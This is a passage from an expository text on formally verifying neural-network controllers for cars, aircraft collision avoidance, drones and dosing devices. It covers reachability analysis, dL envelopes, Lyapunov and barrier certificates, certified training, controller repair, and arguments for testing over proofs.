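Open-loop verification means proving a relation between a network's inputs and outputs, without considering the plant. Suppose the developer wants to prove that the output a stays between −5 and 2 for every distance d from 10 to 20. Testing can't prove this because there are infinitely many distances in that range. A verifier instead computes bounds on each ReLU's output, which here are 0 to 8 for the first and 0 to 1 for the second. If the verifier treats the two outputs as independent, it can show only that a lies between −6 and 3, which is correct but too loose to prove the property.

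So the verifier splits the problem at 19 m. Below that distance, the second ReLU is always 0 and the first is at most 7, so a is between −5 and 2. Above it, both ReLUs pass on their input unchanged, the terms with d cancel, and a is exactly 2. Together, the two cases prove the property.

According to *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), the best verifiers use sloping lines instead of constants as bounds. When the bounds are too loose, these verifiers either divide the input range or treat a neuron's active and inactive cases separately, a procedure called branch and bound. They can compute bounds for many of the resulting subproblems in parallel on graphics processors.

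None of this shows that the car is safe, because a property proved of the network alone leaves out the brakes and the laws of motion. A verifier can prove that the tiny network brakes fully within 12 m of the sign at any speed, since speed isn't among its inputs. That is early enough at 10 m/s, but at 15 m/s the car needs 22.5 m to stop. A car still going 15 m/s when it is 12 m away passes the sign at about 10 m/s.

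### Closed-loop verification

A proof can account for the plant by tracking it and the network together through time. A closed-loop tool starts from a set of states, such as all cars that are 18 to 19 m from the sign at 10 m/s, and bounds the network's output over that set. It then computes every state the plant could reach in one control cycle under those outputs, and repeats both steps from the new set. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) alternates these steps for plants that move in continuous time while the command stays constant within each cycle. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, every car that starts in the first set stays safe for the number of cycles computed.

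The exact sets soon become too complicated to handle. In the method of *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), the sets' complexity grows with the number of ReLUs that could be either active or inactive. That number depends on the size of the starting set, the size of the network and the number of time steps. Most tools therefore use an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains every reachable state and possibly some others. A safety proof based on the larger set is still valid, but the tool carries the extra states into the next cycle, where they produce more.

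The tiny network shows how this happens. It controls cars that start 18 to 19 m from the sign at 10 m/s, and it makes a new decision every 0.1 s cycle. The cars that start farther back accelerate more at first and brake less later, so they end up faster and gain on the ones ahead. After six cycles, the cars' distances from the sign span 0.82 m instead of the initial 1 m.

A tool that describes the cars by a box stores their ranges of distance and speed separately, so it loses the connection between them. It must allow for a fast car at the front and a slow one at the back. Its range of distances grows to 1.12 m over the same six cycles. The box then contains a car that is 11.95 m from the sign and moving at 9.69 m/s, although the nearest real car is at 12.10 m and moving at 9.10 m/s. If the error keeps growing, the box eventually includes unsafe states that no real car reaches. The result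 is then inconclusive, because the developer can't tell whether the network is unsafe or the approximation is too loose.

Better tools postpone this. Akinwande and colleagues' tool, CLIPPER, can carry linear bounds across many cycles, which preserves some of the connections between variables, and it splits sets that grow too large. They compared it with five other tools on discrete-time versions of 12 benchmark problems from a 2025 competition. The problems have 2 to 12 state variables and run for 10 to 50 time steps.

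CLIPPER produced a result for 10 of the 12 problems, compared with eight for CORA, the next best tool. The specification holds in eight of the problems, and CLIPPER certified six of these. No tool could certify the other two, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft. CORA was faster on a unicycle-like vehicle, taking 13 seconds to CLIPPER's 79. Akinwande and colleagues think this is probably because the set of reachable states rotates as the vehicle turns, and CLIPPER's boxes fit a rotated set badly.

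Even a successful run proves nothing about what happens after its last time step. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual limit for such tools at a few hundred steps. At ten decisions a second, 300 steps cover 30 seconds of driving.

A developer could try to get around the limit by showing that a single cycle never takes the car out of the invariant. Teuber and colleagues tried this for cruise control with NNV, a closed-loop tool that accepts only sets with straight edges. The invariant has a curved edge, so such a set can only approximate it. If the set is slightly too large, it contains states from which nothing can prevent a crash, and every network fails the check. If it is slightly too small, it leaves out the states near the edge, where mistakes are most likely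 to be dangerous. With one choice of settings, the check passed the network they already knew was unsafe.

### VerSAILLE: reusing a proved envelope

Teuber and colleagues instead propose VerSAILLE, short for "Verifiably Safe AI via Logically Linked Envelopes". It starts from a control envelope already proved safe in dL, together with its invariant. ModelPlex turns the envelope into a controller monitor, just as it does for a guard. The developer then uses a network verifier to check whether the network's action violates the monitor's condition in any state inside the invariant, rather than evaluating the monitor while the car drives.

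For the stop-sign car, take an envelope in which the controller may always brake fully, and may choose any acceleration between −b and A when the guard for full acceleration holds. With d for the distance to the sign and a⁺ for the network's output, the network has to satisfy

```
v ≥ 0 ∧ v² ≤ 2bd  →
( a⁺ = −b  ∨  ( −b ≤ a⁺ ≤ A ∧ 2bd ≥ v² + (A+b)(Aε² + 2εv) ) )
```

The first line is the invariant and the second is the monitor. The verifier searches for values of d and v that satisfy the first line while the network's output violates the second. If it proves that none exist, VerSAILLE's main theorem allows the developer to replace the envelope in the proved dL formula with the network, and the resulting formula, `init → [(network; plant)*] safe`, is still valid.

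The theorem follows by the same induction over control cycles as the proof of the envelope. In any state inside the invariant, the network's action satisfies the monitor, so the envelope allows it. The dL proof then shows that the car stays inside the invariant, so the guarantee has no time limit.

An open-loop verifier is enough for this because the dL proof already covers the motion. The verifier checks one decision at a time and doesn't have to track a set of cars over time, so error doesn't accumulate from cycle to cycle. Open-loop verification had lacked a property worth proving, and the envelope provides one.

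On the cruise-control problem, Teuber and colleagues compared their verifier with four closed-loop tools from a 2022 competition, which they ran on only 0.009 percent of the state space. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety there over a time horizon of 0.1 seconds, and the other three reached no result in any of the configurations tried. The new verifier analysed the whole state space in 124 seconds, with no limit on the time horizon. The comparison is somewhat unfair to closed-loop tools, because they are designed to prove safety for a limited time from a given starting set, and newer ones such as CLIPPER are much faster. However, the newer tools still prove safety only for a limited time.

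VerSAILLE also inherits the assumptions of the dL model, such as the strength of the brakes. A guarded system can include a model monitor that detects when these assumptions fail. Without any monitoring, a network gives no warning of such a failure, so even a developer who trusts the proof of the network has a reason to keep the model monitor.

### The check on the stop-sign car

At 10 m/s, with b = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.1 s, the invariant requires d ≥ 10 m. The monitor allows any acceleration from −5 to 2 m/s² if d is at least 11.41 m, and only −5 m/s² if the car is closer.

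The tiny network passes. Below 12 m it always outputs −5, which covers all distances from 10 to 11.41 m. Beyond that its output lies between −5 and 2, as the branch-and-bound calculation showed.

Now replace 12 with 11, and 19 with 18 so that the largest output stays at 2:

a = −5 + ReLU(d−11) − ReLU(d−18)

This network fails for distances between 11 and 11.41 m. At 11.2 m it outputs −4.8, where the monitor accepts only −5. The car would still stop in time, because braking at 4.8 m/s² for one cycle and fully afterwards takes about 10.04 m. The action is safe but lies outside this envelope. With the wider envelope from the stop-sign example, which tests the guard for the chosen acceleration, the second network would also pass at this speed. A narrow envelope thus causes false alarms during verification as well as needless interventions while driving.

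This calculation covers a single speed, but the car's speed changes as soon as it brakes. The full query covers all speeds, and the first network fails it too. At 20 m/s and 41 m from the sign, the car is inside the invariant because it can stop in 40 m. The network's only input is the distance, and it accelerates. A tenth of a second later, the car is moving at 20.2 m/s with 38.99 m to go and needs 40.80 m to stop.

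### How Mosaic handles curved boundaries

The full query contains v², but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions in a fixed format. Monitors for vehicles usually contain products and squares, in formulas that nest "and", "or" and "if" several levels deep. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed Mosaic, a procedure that turns such a query into many simple ones that an ordinary linear verifier can handle. NCubeV, the tool from the highway study, implements Mosaic.

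Mosaic first encloses each curve between straight lines. In the stop-sign invariant, v² ≤ 10d, the curve v² lies above the line 22v − 121, so every state in the invariant also satisfies the linear condition 22v − 121 ≤ 10d. For speeds between 10 and 12 m/s, the line is never more than 1 below the curve, so the linear condition admits states up to 10 cm outside the invariant. Because the verifier searches this slightly larger region, it can't miss a real counterexample, but it may raise a false alarm by finding one in the extra 10 cm.

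Next, Mosaic divides the formula into cases according to which of its elementary comparisons, such as "the speed is at least 10", are true. For one of the aircraft networks described below, the formula has 110 such comparisons, and its logical structure permits up to 39 trillion combinations. Most of them are impossible, for example because they require a speed both below 5 and above 10. Listing all the combinations before discarding the impossible ones would take far too long, so Mosaic checks the arithmetic while it builds each combination and drops it as soon as a contradiction appears.

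Of the 39 trillion combinations, about 66,700 are possible. Many of these concern the same inputs and differ only in what they require of the output, so a verifier that checked them one by one would analyse the same part of the network repeatedly. Mosaic instead groups all the output conditions for a region of inputs into one query. This leaves about 19,000 queries, whose input regions don't overlap, or about 70 percent fewer than checking each possible combination separately.

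The last step removes the false alarms. A ReLU network's input space divides into regions, and within each region the same neurons are active and the output is a linear function of the inputs. When the linear verifier reports a counterexample, Mosaic takes the whole region around it and uses a nonlinear arithmetic solver to test the original nonlinear conditions there, with only the network's inputs as unknowns. For the cruise-control network, this step discarded between 1,306 and 5,658 suspected regions, depending on the approximation. Teuber and colleagues prove that Mosaic reports a violation exactly when a real one exists within the given input ranges.

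### The collision-avoidance networks

Their main case study is a set of networks for a vertical version of ACAS X, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. The system advises the pilot to climb, descend or refrain from one of the two. It uses a separate network for each previous advisory, and each network has six layers of 45 neurons. The networks should prevent near mid-air collisions, which the system's designers define as aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, while disturbing the pilot as little as possible.

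Teuber and colleagues reused an envelope and an invariant from an earlier verification of ACAS X in dL. They assumed that the other aircraft, the intruder, stays in level flight. Under this assumption, they covered height differences of up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds of up to 100 feet per second, and encounters between 6 and 40 seconds away.

| Previous advisory | Result | Running time | Counterexample regions | Time to the first one |
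|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | none | |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | none | |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 | 0.04 h |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 | 0.08 h |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 | 0.97 h |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 | 0.36 h |
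| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 | 1.39 h |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 | 0.53 h |

In one of the counterexamples, the pilot is following an advisory to climb at at least 1,500 feet per minute. The network then advises descending at at least 1,500 feet per minute, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later. The near collision was avoidable because the encounter began inside the invariant.

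The proof for "do not climb" depended on Mosaic's last step. The linear approximation alone produced counterexamples for this network, all of them false alarms, so a method that stopped at the approximation could not have certified the network.

The number of regions doesn't show how often a pilot would meet a dangerous advisory, because a region may be tiny and the verifier gives rare and common encounters the same weight. The verifier takes a long time on the unsafe networks because it lists every region. A developer who only wants to know whether a network is unsafe can find out in 2 to 83 minutes.

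The two positive results don't cover the advisory "clear of conflict", which tells the pilot that no action is necessary, so they don't rule out a collision after the system gives that advisory by mistake. They also assume that the intruder flies level. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples for both networks. Finally, the system switches to another network whenever its advisory changes, so a flight that begins with one of the two safe networks can continue with one of the six unsafe ones.

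In these studies, the method has so far found faults in more networks than it has certified. The two highway networks failed the same kind of check, as did the Zeppelin's controller and the first version of the larger cruise-control network. Teuber and colleagues think the main obstacle to further case studies is the shortage of controllers that are safe for unlimited time.

### Joining the two proofs

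In a VerSAILLE guarantee, KeYmaera X checks the proof of the envelope and NCubeV checks the network. Daggitt and colleagues, including Teuber himself, point out that the theorem connecting the two is proved on paper. No program confirms that the formula given to the network verifier is the one the envelope proof needs. If somebody mistypes a unit or swaps two inputs, both checks may be correct while the combination proves nothing about the car.

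Daggitt and colleagues connect the halves through Vehicle, a language for specifying what a network must do. From one specification, Vehicle generates a training objective, queries for the network solver Marabou, and definitions for an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof as a person builds it. The 2026 version supports the provers Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. The person uses one of these to prove that any network with the specified property makes the whole system safe, and Marabou checks that the actual network has that property.

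Their first example is a car that drives along a straight road in a crosswind. In each time step the wind changes by at most 1 unit, and the sensor's reading of the car's sideways position is off by at most 0.25. The network receives the current reading s and the previous reading r, and its output is added to the car's sideways velocity. The specification requires the output to lie within 1.25 of r − 2s whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25.

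The number 1.25 follows from the equations of motion. Suppose the output is r − 2s + δ, where δ is the network's deviation from the formula. If we insert this into the equations for the next time step, the old position, the velocity and the accumulated wind all cancel, and what remains is

next position = change in wind − 2·(current sensor error) + (previous sensor error) + δ

The four terms are at most 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 1.25 in size, so the car is always less than 3 units from the centre of the road. The next reading is then below 3.25, so the specification applies again in the following step. Daggitt and colleagues proved in all four provers that this car stays safe indefinitely.

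Vehicle connects the halves mechanically, but the crosswind model moves in discrete steps and its network property is linear. VerSAILLE handles continuous motion and nonlinear conditions, which most vehicles need. Vehicle can already express nonlinear conditions, but the solvers that can check them don't yet support the standard input format it requires, so it can't yet adopt benchmarks like those from the closed-loop competition.

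The theorem provers also don't check the network result themselves. It enters the proof as an axiom in Rocq and Imandra, and as an assumption in Isabelle/HOL. Anyone who relies on the final theorem therefore has to trust Vehicle and Marabou as well as the prover. Solvers that produce checkable proofs could close this gap, and Daggitt and colleagues expect to connect them to Vehicle later.

Their second example does have a continuous plant. A medical device chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, and the drug's concentration in the blood must never exceed a safe limit. The network's five inputs are the current concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. Its specification requires that the current concentration plus the peak the new dose will add stay within the limit. The proof assumes that enough time passes between doses for each one to reach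 its peak. After that, the drug from earlier doses only decays, so the total concentration can't rise above the sum bounded by the specification. An induction of about 1,200 lines in Rocq extends this result to any number of doses.

The Rocq proof holds for any two different positive rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, but Marabou checks the network for only one pair of rates, so a patient with other rates needs another check. The network, which has hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, passed Marabou's check after Daggitt and colleagues used the specification itself to train it.

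## The case for training agents so that they can be proved safe

Daggitt and colleagues trained their dosing network on the specification it was later checked against, and it passed. The Zeppelin's controller and the first highway network learned from reward alone, and verifiers found dangerous actions in both. Some researchers conclude that verification should shape training. Ordinary training does not favor networks whose outputs are easy to bound, so even a safe network may fail a check.

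VerSAILLE also needs an invariant that somebody has already found and proved in dL. If training can produce an invariant together with the controller, the developer can attempt a proof for plants that nobody has analysed by hand. The invariant is then a certificate, a function of the state whose properties imply that the system is safe or stable.

### Lyapunov and barrier certificates

Take a system with a single state variable x that should stay near 0. In each step it moves to

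x⁺ = 1.2x + u

where u is the control. Without control, x grows by 20 percent per step. With u = −0.5x, the next state is x⁺ = 0.7x, so x² shrinks to 0.49x² at every step. A system that starts with |x| ≤ 1 therefore never leaves that set, and it approaches 0.

The function V(x) = x² is a Lyapunov function for this system. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the general conditions. Let g(x) be the next state under the controller, and let S be a set that the system never leaves and that contains the target state. Every run from S converges to the target if, for some κ > 0,

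- V is 0 at the target
- V is positive everywhere else in S
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1−κ)V(x) for every x in S.

In the example, κ can be as large as 0.51. To obtain a suitable S, the developer picks a box B around the target and a threshold ρ, and takes the states in the box where V is below ρ. A verifier then has to show that every x in the box satisfies

V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1−κ)V(x) and g(x) ∈ B

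The first alternative exempts states outside S. Without it, the check would often fail even for a valid certificate, because the controller may be unable to hold a system that starts in a corner of the box.

A barrier function h covers safety without requiring convergence. The safe set consists of the states where h(x) ≥ 0. For a plant that moves in continuous time according to x' = f(x), with the controller included in f, the condition is

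∇h(x)·f(x) ≥ −αh(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0

for some α > 0. The left side is the rate at which h changes as the system moves. Far inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. Closer to the edge it must fall more slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all.

The stop-sign invariant is a barrier function derived by hand, h = 2b(m−x) − v². When the car accelerates at a, h changes at the rate −2v(b+a), which is zero under full braking. With b = 5 m/s² and α = 1, a car at 10 m/s may hold its speed 20 m from the sign, but must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder at 15 m. These limits are for a controller that reacts continuously, so they leave out the reaction time ε.

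Certificates can also allow for disturbances. If a gust can shift the state by up to 0.3 in either direction, the small system follows x⁺ = 0.7x + w with |w| ≤ 0.3. When |x| ≤ 1, the next state is at most 0.7 + 0.3 = 1 in size, so x stays within the set, although it no longer settles at 0.

Any function that meets the conditions at every relevant state is a valid certificate, however the developer found it. The developer can therefore train a neural network to serve as V or h and rely entirely on the check after training to confirm that it is valid.

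### The counterexample-guided loop

The most direct way to use the check in training is a loop. The developer trains a controller and a certificate until the conditions hold at a set of sample states. A verifier then searches the whole region for a state where the conditions fail. If it finds one, the developer adds that state to the training data and trains again. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no such state exists.

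For the small system, let the controller be u = −kx, and suppose training starts with k = 0.1, so the next state is 1.1x. The verifier reports a violation at x = 1, where V rises from 1 to 1.21. Training on this state increases k until it passes 0.2 and V no longer rises there. The next check succeeds, because any k that keeps V from rising at x = 1 also keeps it from rising at every other state.

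Neural networks lack this property. Correcting one region can disturb another, so the loop may need many rounds and has no general guarantee of ending. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to look for other repair methods.

Each round needs a fast check. α,β-CROWN, the verifier in Li and colleagues' tutorial, starts with a quick search for a violation, following the gradient towards larger violations from many states at once. If it finds none, it computes bounds over the region. If the bounds are inconclusive, it turns to branch and bound, which splits the region into pieces and can handle tens of thousands of them at once. A run can therefore end with a proof, a counterexample, or neither if time runs out.

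### Bounding the whole condition

An open-loop verifier, as described so far, bounds only the network's output, but a Lyapunov condition also involves the plant and the certificate V. α,β-CROWN treats the network, plant and certificate as one function, breaks it down into elementary operations such as addition, multiplication, sine and ReLU, and bounds it directly. For continuous-time systems, it also includes the operations that compute the gradient of V.

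The small system shows why the type of bound matters. If x lies between −1 and 1, a tool that bounds 1.2x and −0.5x separately gets an upper bound of 1.7 on the next state. A tool that propagates linear expressions adds the coefficients to get 0.7x and proves that the next state is at most 0.7.

α,β-CROWN encloses each nonlinear operation between two lines. For example, if the input z of a ReLU lies between −1 and 3, the output is at most 0.75(z+1). It is also at least αz for any α between 0 and 1, and the tool can choose the α that gives the better result. The tool works backwards from the final condition to the state variables, replacing each nonlinear operation with its lines. Li and colleagues compare the amount of computation to that of computing a gradient, which training does at every step anyway.

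The tutorial demonstrates a stability check on a controlled Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system with two state variables. Much of its advice is about how to phrase a certificate's conditions, because the verifier accepts only boxes as input regions.

### Putting the bound into the training

These bounds are differentiable, so a training algorithm can compute how each weight affects them. Certified training includes the verifier's bound for an entire region in the loss. Whereas the counterexample loop corrects the network at states where a search has found violations, certified training reduces the worst value that the bounds allow anywhere in the region. This also pushes the network towards a form that the verifier can bound tightly.

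Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, trained a controller for a simulated quadrotor in this way. The model has ten state variables: three each for position, velocity and orientation, and one for thrust. The controller should follow any path the drone can physically fly. They proved a property called contraction, which means that any two runs of the system approach each other at a steady rate, because a Lyapunov function for one target state isn't enough to cover every path. The small system also contracts, because each step multiplies the distance between two runs by 0.7.

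For the quadrotor, a second network, which serves as the certificate, defines the distance between runs, weighting the state variables differently in different states. Contraction requires a 10 × 10 matrix, calculated from the dynamics and both networks, to satisfy an eigenvalue condition throughout the region. Bound propagation gives a range for each of the matrix's 100 entries. Testing every combination of extreme values would require checking 2¹⁰⁰ matrices, but a theorem from 1994 reduces the number to 1,024.

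The researchers also had to write the condition in a form that gives bounds tight enough to prove it. In a one-variable example, the condition requires that a quantity never be positive. The standard formula bounds the quantity between −5.75 and 1.5, while their equivalent formula bounds it between −5 and 0, so only theirs proves the condition.

Their loss is zero only when the bounds prove the condition for the whole region, so reaching zero completes the proof. They began with a region 1 percent as wide as the final one and enlarged it each time the loss reached zero. Both networks have two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Training took 10,479 steps and 644 seconds on a desktop computer and produced a certificate for all ten dimensions.

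### Repairing a controller that fails

Suppose a developer has a controller that performs well, but verification finds a fault. Blocking the last action before the accident may not prevent it. A car that is 9 m from the stop sign at 10 m/s can't stop in time, so the correction has to come earlier. Retraining can correct the earlier action, but it also changes the network in many other places.

ReachECO, by Kresse and colleagues, makes local changes instead. It works with controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and apply one fixed action in each. Kresse and colleagues use a differentiable weightless controller, which learns by gradient descent like an ordinary network but converts exactly into a logic circuit. The verifier can look up the action for each cell, so it has to approximate only the plant, not the controller.

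ReachECO computes the reachable states forwards, cycle by cycle. If they include an unsafe state, it looks for a different action in the cell the system came from. If no action helps, it goes back one cycle and looks for an action that keeps the system safe for two cycles, then for three, and so on. It records states from which nothing helps, to avoid them in later searches. Since a cell can have only one action, a constraint solver then selects changes that are compatible with each other and keep the controller close to the original. Verification resumes from the earliest cycle that the changes affect.

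Kresse and colleagues prove that this procedure always ends, either with a certified controller or with the answer "unknown". If it searches the actions exhaustively, it finds a repair whenever the given cells and actions allow one that the over-approximation can show to be safe.

They tested it on adaptive cruise control, where the state is the distance to the car in front and the relative speed. The table gives averages for starting distances of up to 100 m. "Boundary known" means the method was given the exact line between states where braking can still prevent a crash and states where it can't.

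| Method | Certified | Time | Share of behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO, boundary known | yes | 2 s | 8.2% |
| Retraining with the verifier BBReach, boundary known | yes | 25 s | 96.9% |
| Retraining a ReLU network with NCubeV, boundary known | yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% |
| ReachECO, boundary unknown | yes | 19 s | 12.6% |
| Retraining with STLGym, boundary unknown | no | 47 s | 41.4% |

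STLGym derives a reward from a formal safety requirement but doesn't verify the retrained agent, and the time reported for it covers only the retraining. REASSURE patched the ReLU network and changed only 1.2 percent of its behaviour, but the verifier NCubeV couldn't check the patched network because it doesn't support the patch's architecture. Even a small correction is of little use to a developer who needs a proof if the verifier can't check the corrected network.

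The 19 seconds for the unknown boundary depended on a hint that limited ReachECO to full braking as the only alternative action. With all 11 possible actions, the search was infeasible for this starting region, because some repairs required looking at least 11 cycles ahead, which gives about 285 billion (11^11) sequences. The search for the docking spacecraft, described next, similarly relied on a backup controller. The developer therefore still needs to know a fallback that usually works, which is some of the knowledge that a guard requires.

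No entrant in the 2025 verification competition could certify the docking spacecraft for the whole required set of starting states. Kresse and colleagues trained three new controllers for it and certified all three from a larger set of starting states until docking, which took more than 850 time steps. Repair and verification together took between 15 and 65 minutes. One controller needed no changes and another needed changes in five cells. The third had failed in about a quarter of simulated runs, and ReachECO corrected it by changing 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total. The result shows how much the choice of controller can help verification, though it doesn't certify the competition's own network.

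In a third experiment, a car had to steer around two obstacles. It completed 1,000 simulated runs safely, yet the verifier found a possible collision after three cycles. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the car then passed verification. The simulated runs almost never visited some of these cells. The original car may have had a rare fault there, or the over-approximation may have included states the car could never reach.

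Kresse and colleagues compare a repaired controller to one with a sparse shield that is built in beforehand and requires no safety calculations while the machine runs.

### Composing policies into longer tasks

A single certificate for a long task can be hard to find, so some researchers divide the task into stages, each with its own policy and proof. Suppose one policy drives a car up to a junction and another makes the turn. If the proof for the turn covers only speeds below 5 m/s, the first policy must be proved to arrive below 5 m/s. In general, the region where one stage ends must lie within the next stage's starting region. Each proof must cover its whole starting region, since nobody knows in advance exactly where the previous stage will finish.

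Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, apply this to systems with random disturbances, where a policy can usually guarantee success only with a certain probability. Their certificate for one stage is a function V with four properties:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least λ in every unsafe state, for some λ greater than 1.
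- Outside the target region, as long as V is at most λ, its expected value falls by at least a fixed amount in each step.

The policy then has a probability of at least 1 − 1/λ of reaching the target without entering an unsafe state. V starts at 1 or less and falls on average, so the chance that it ever climbs to λ is at most 1/λ. Žikelić and colleagues improve this bound by using the system's limited movement per step, which means V takes many steps to reach λ. In an example with values typical of their experiment, λ = 100 guarantees a success probability of at least 99.87 percent instead of 99 percent.

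The guarantees of successive stages can be multiplied because each bound holds from any state in the stage's starting region and the disturbances are independent from step to step. The algorithm represents the task as a graph, with regions as nodes and stages as edges, and looks for a route whose guarantees have a high enough product.

In the experiment, an agent had to cross a square of nine rooms from one corner to the opposite one without touching a wall. The state was just the agent's position in two dimensions, and random noise perturbed every move. A single policy trained for the whole task had no guarantee and sometimes hit a wall. The algorithm then tried to certify stages between rooms, with a limit of four hours for each. The most obvious route failed because it required a stage that the verifier couldn't certify. Another route had three stages with guaranteed success probabilities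 of 72.3, 61.5 and 74.5 percent, which together guarantee a 33 percent probability of completing the whole task.

That is far too low for a vehicle, although the agent hit no walls in the simulated runs that the paper plots. The longer the task, the stronger the guarantee each stage needs. Ten stages guaranteed at 99 percent each give an overall guarantee of only about 90 percent, and reaching 99 percent overall requires about 99.9 percent per stage. Proofs without probabilities avoid this loss, since any number of certain stages gives a certain result. With either kind of proof, an agent can gain abilities one stage at a time, and the existing proofs remain valid as long as the plant and the old policies stay the same.

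### Rewards from monitors and penalties for blocked actions

Changing only the reward is an easier way to bring verification into training. Qian and Mitsch, and later Mitsch alone, derive part of the reward from the monitor of a verified model. However, Fulton and co-authors found that penalizing an agent for the actions its guard blocked lowered its performance. Alshiekh and colleagues' grid experiment also suggests that such penalties hurt performance, but the agent that succeeded without them could also rank several actions, which may have contributed to its success.

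A reward derived from the inequality in the monitor can give the agent information that a fixed penalty for blocked actions does not. At 10 m/s with a reaction time of 0.1 s, the stop-sign car needs 11.41 m to accelerate safely. If it tries to accelerate at 11.3 m, it is 11 cm short, and at 10.1 m it is 1.31 m short. The fixed penalty is the same for both attempts, but the derived reward can subtract the shortfall, so the agent learns which attempt was worse and in which direction to improve. The derived reward can also be zero whenever the inequality holds, so that the agent is not penalized for driving close to the limit.

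A penalty for blocked actions may also teach the agent to avoid places where it has been blocked, even if the best route passes through them. The guard has already prevented the accident, so the agent gives up reward without becoming safer. This would explain the lower performance, but it should be tested directly by training the same agent on the same task, once with each kind of reward.

Training with either reward doesn't prove anything about the final policy. At best, more of the policy's actions will lie inside the envelope, which would make a later proof more likely to succeed.

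### Whether provable agents are less capable

Training an agent so that it can be proved safe restricts it. The agent may have to use a small network or choose from a finite set of actions, and an algorithm that searches for a certificate can discard a better policy because the verifier can't prove it safe. In the experiments so far, the measured loss in reward is small. The three docking controllers averaged rewards of 2.99 to 3.07 after repair, compared with 3.10 for the competition's conventional network, and the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. For cruise control, repair raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861.

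These tasks are easy cases for the view because safe behavior in them also tends to earn high reward, and because they have few state variables. Kresse and colleagues point to earlier results in which weightless controllers performed about as well as conventional networks on a much harder task, controlling a simulated humanoid. But those results concern reward, and the paper's own repair experiments cover only low-dimensional systems. Kresse and colleagues call higher dimensions the most important challenge ahead. The evidence therefore supports the claim that a controller for a simple task can be proved safe with little loss of performance. It is still unknown whether an agent with broad abilities could perform well under the same restrictions.

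### How much a certificate covers

A certificate may hold only in a small part of the state space, sometimes because of physical limits. Suppose the control in the small system can't exceed 0.1 in size. At x = 0.6, even the strongest correction gives 1.2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.62, so the state grows however well the controller was trained. Controllers can bring the system back to 0 only from |x| < 0.5, so no certificate can extend further. The cruise-control proofs come close to such a limit, covering about 96 percent of the states in the chosen range from which the car can avoid a crash.

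The quadrotor's region extends 10 m in each direction from the centre and includes speeds of up to 5 m/s along each axis and roll and pitch angles of up to 22.5 degrees. The proof of contraction applies only while the drone remains in this region, and it doesn't establish that the drone will remain there. Harapanahalli and colleagues give a simple sufficient condition for staying inside. To meet this condition with their settings, even a drone that is supposed to hover level at the centre must start within about 6 cm of its intended position, assuming that everything else is exactly right. A more precise calculation might allow larger errors but is difficult to carry out.

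In simulation, the controller did much better than this. Drones that started all over the region followed the planned paths, and some left the region and returned. The proof also sets no limit on the control inputs, although a real quadrotor can change its thrust and orientation only at a limited rate. As with the small system, adding that limit could shrink the region from which recovery is possible.

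## The case for relying mainly on testing and operating evidence

Flying a real drone would show how it copes with a gust or a damaged propeller, which neither the quadrotor's certificate nor its simulated flights establish. People who rely mainly on testing make the same point about cars and aircraft, arguing that a proof applies to a model rather than to the world where accidents happen. A mile on a public road tests the sensors, the network and the brakes together, among other drivers. It can also expose the car to hazards that nobody thought to model, such as the cyclist missing from the stop-sign formula.

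Some support for this view comes from within formal verification. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) suggest that it may be impossible even to list the variables needed to model rush-hour traffic around a self-driving car. A vaguer model can cover more, but the verifier is then likely to report so many spurious failures that its results are useless. They also propose formally specifying the behaviour of the whole car, for example the minimum distance it must keep from any object, rather than that of the neural network that recognises pedestrians. A test can check that distance without a model of the network.

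Waiting for proofs may also lead to more deaths. Waymo, which runs a driverless ride-hailing service in several American cities, cites a study by RAND, a research organisation, on when to deploy driverless cars. The study found that deploying cars that crash only slightly less often than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Waymo has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but that doesn't determine whether it is correct.

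### How many miles a test needs

Suppose a car has a fixed probability r of a fatal failure in each mile, independently of all other miles. Its chance of driving n miles without one is (1−r)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−rn) when r is small. A clean record supports the claim that the rate is below r, at 95 percent confidence, if a car with rate r would produce such a record at most 5 percent of the time. This requires

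n ≥ ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven, so n is about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock got the same number in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study, and calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. They also asked two harder questions, because a real fleet will have some failures.

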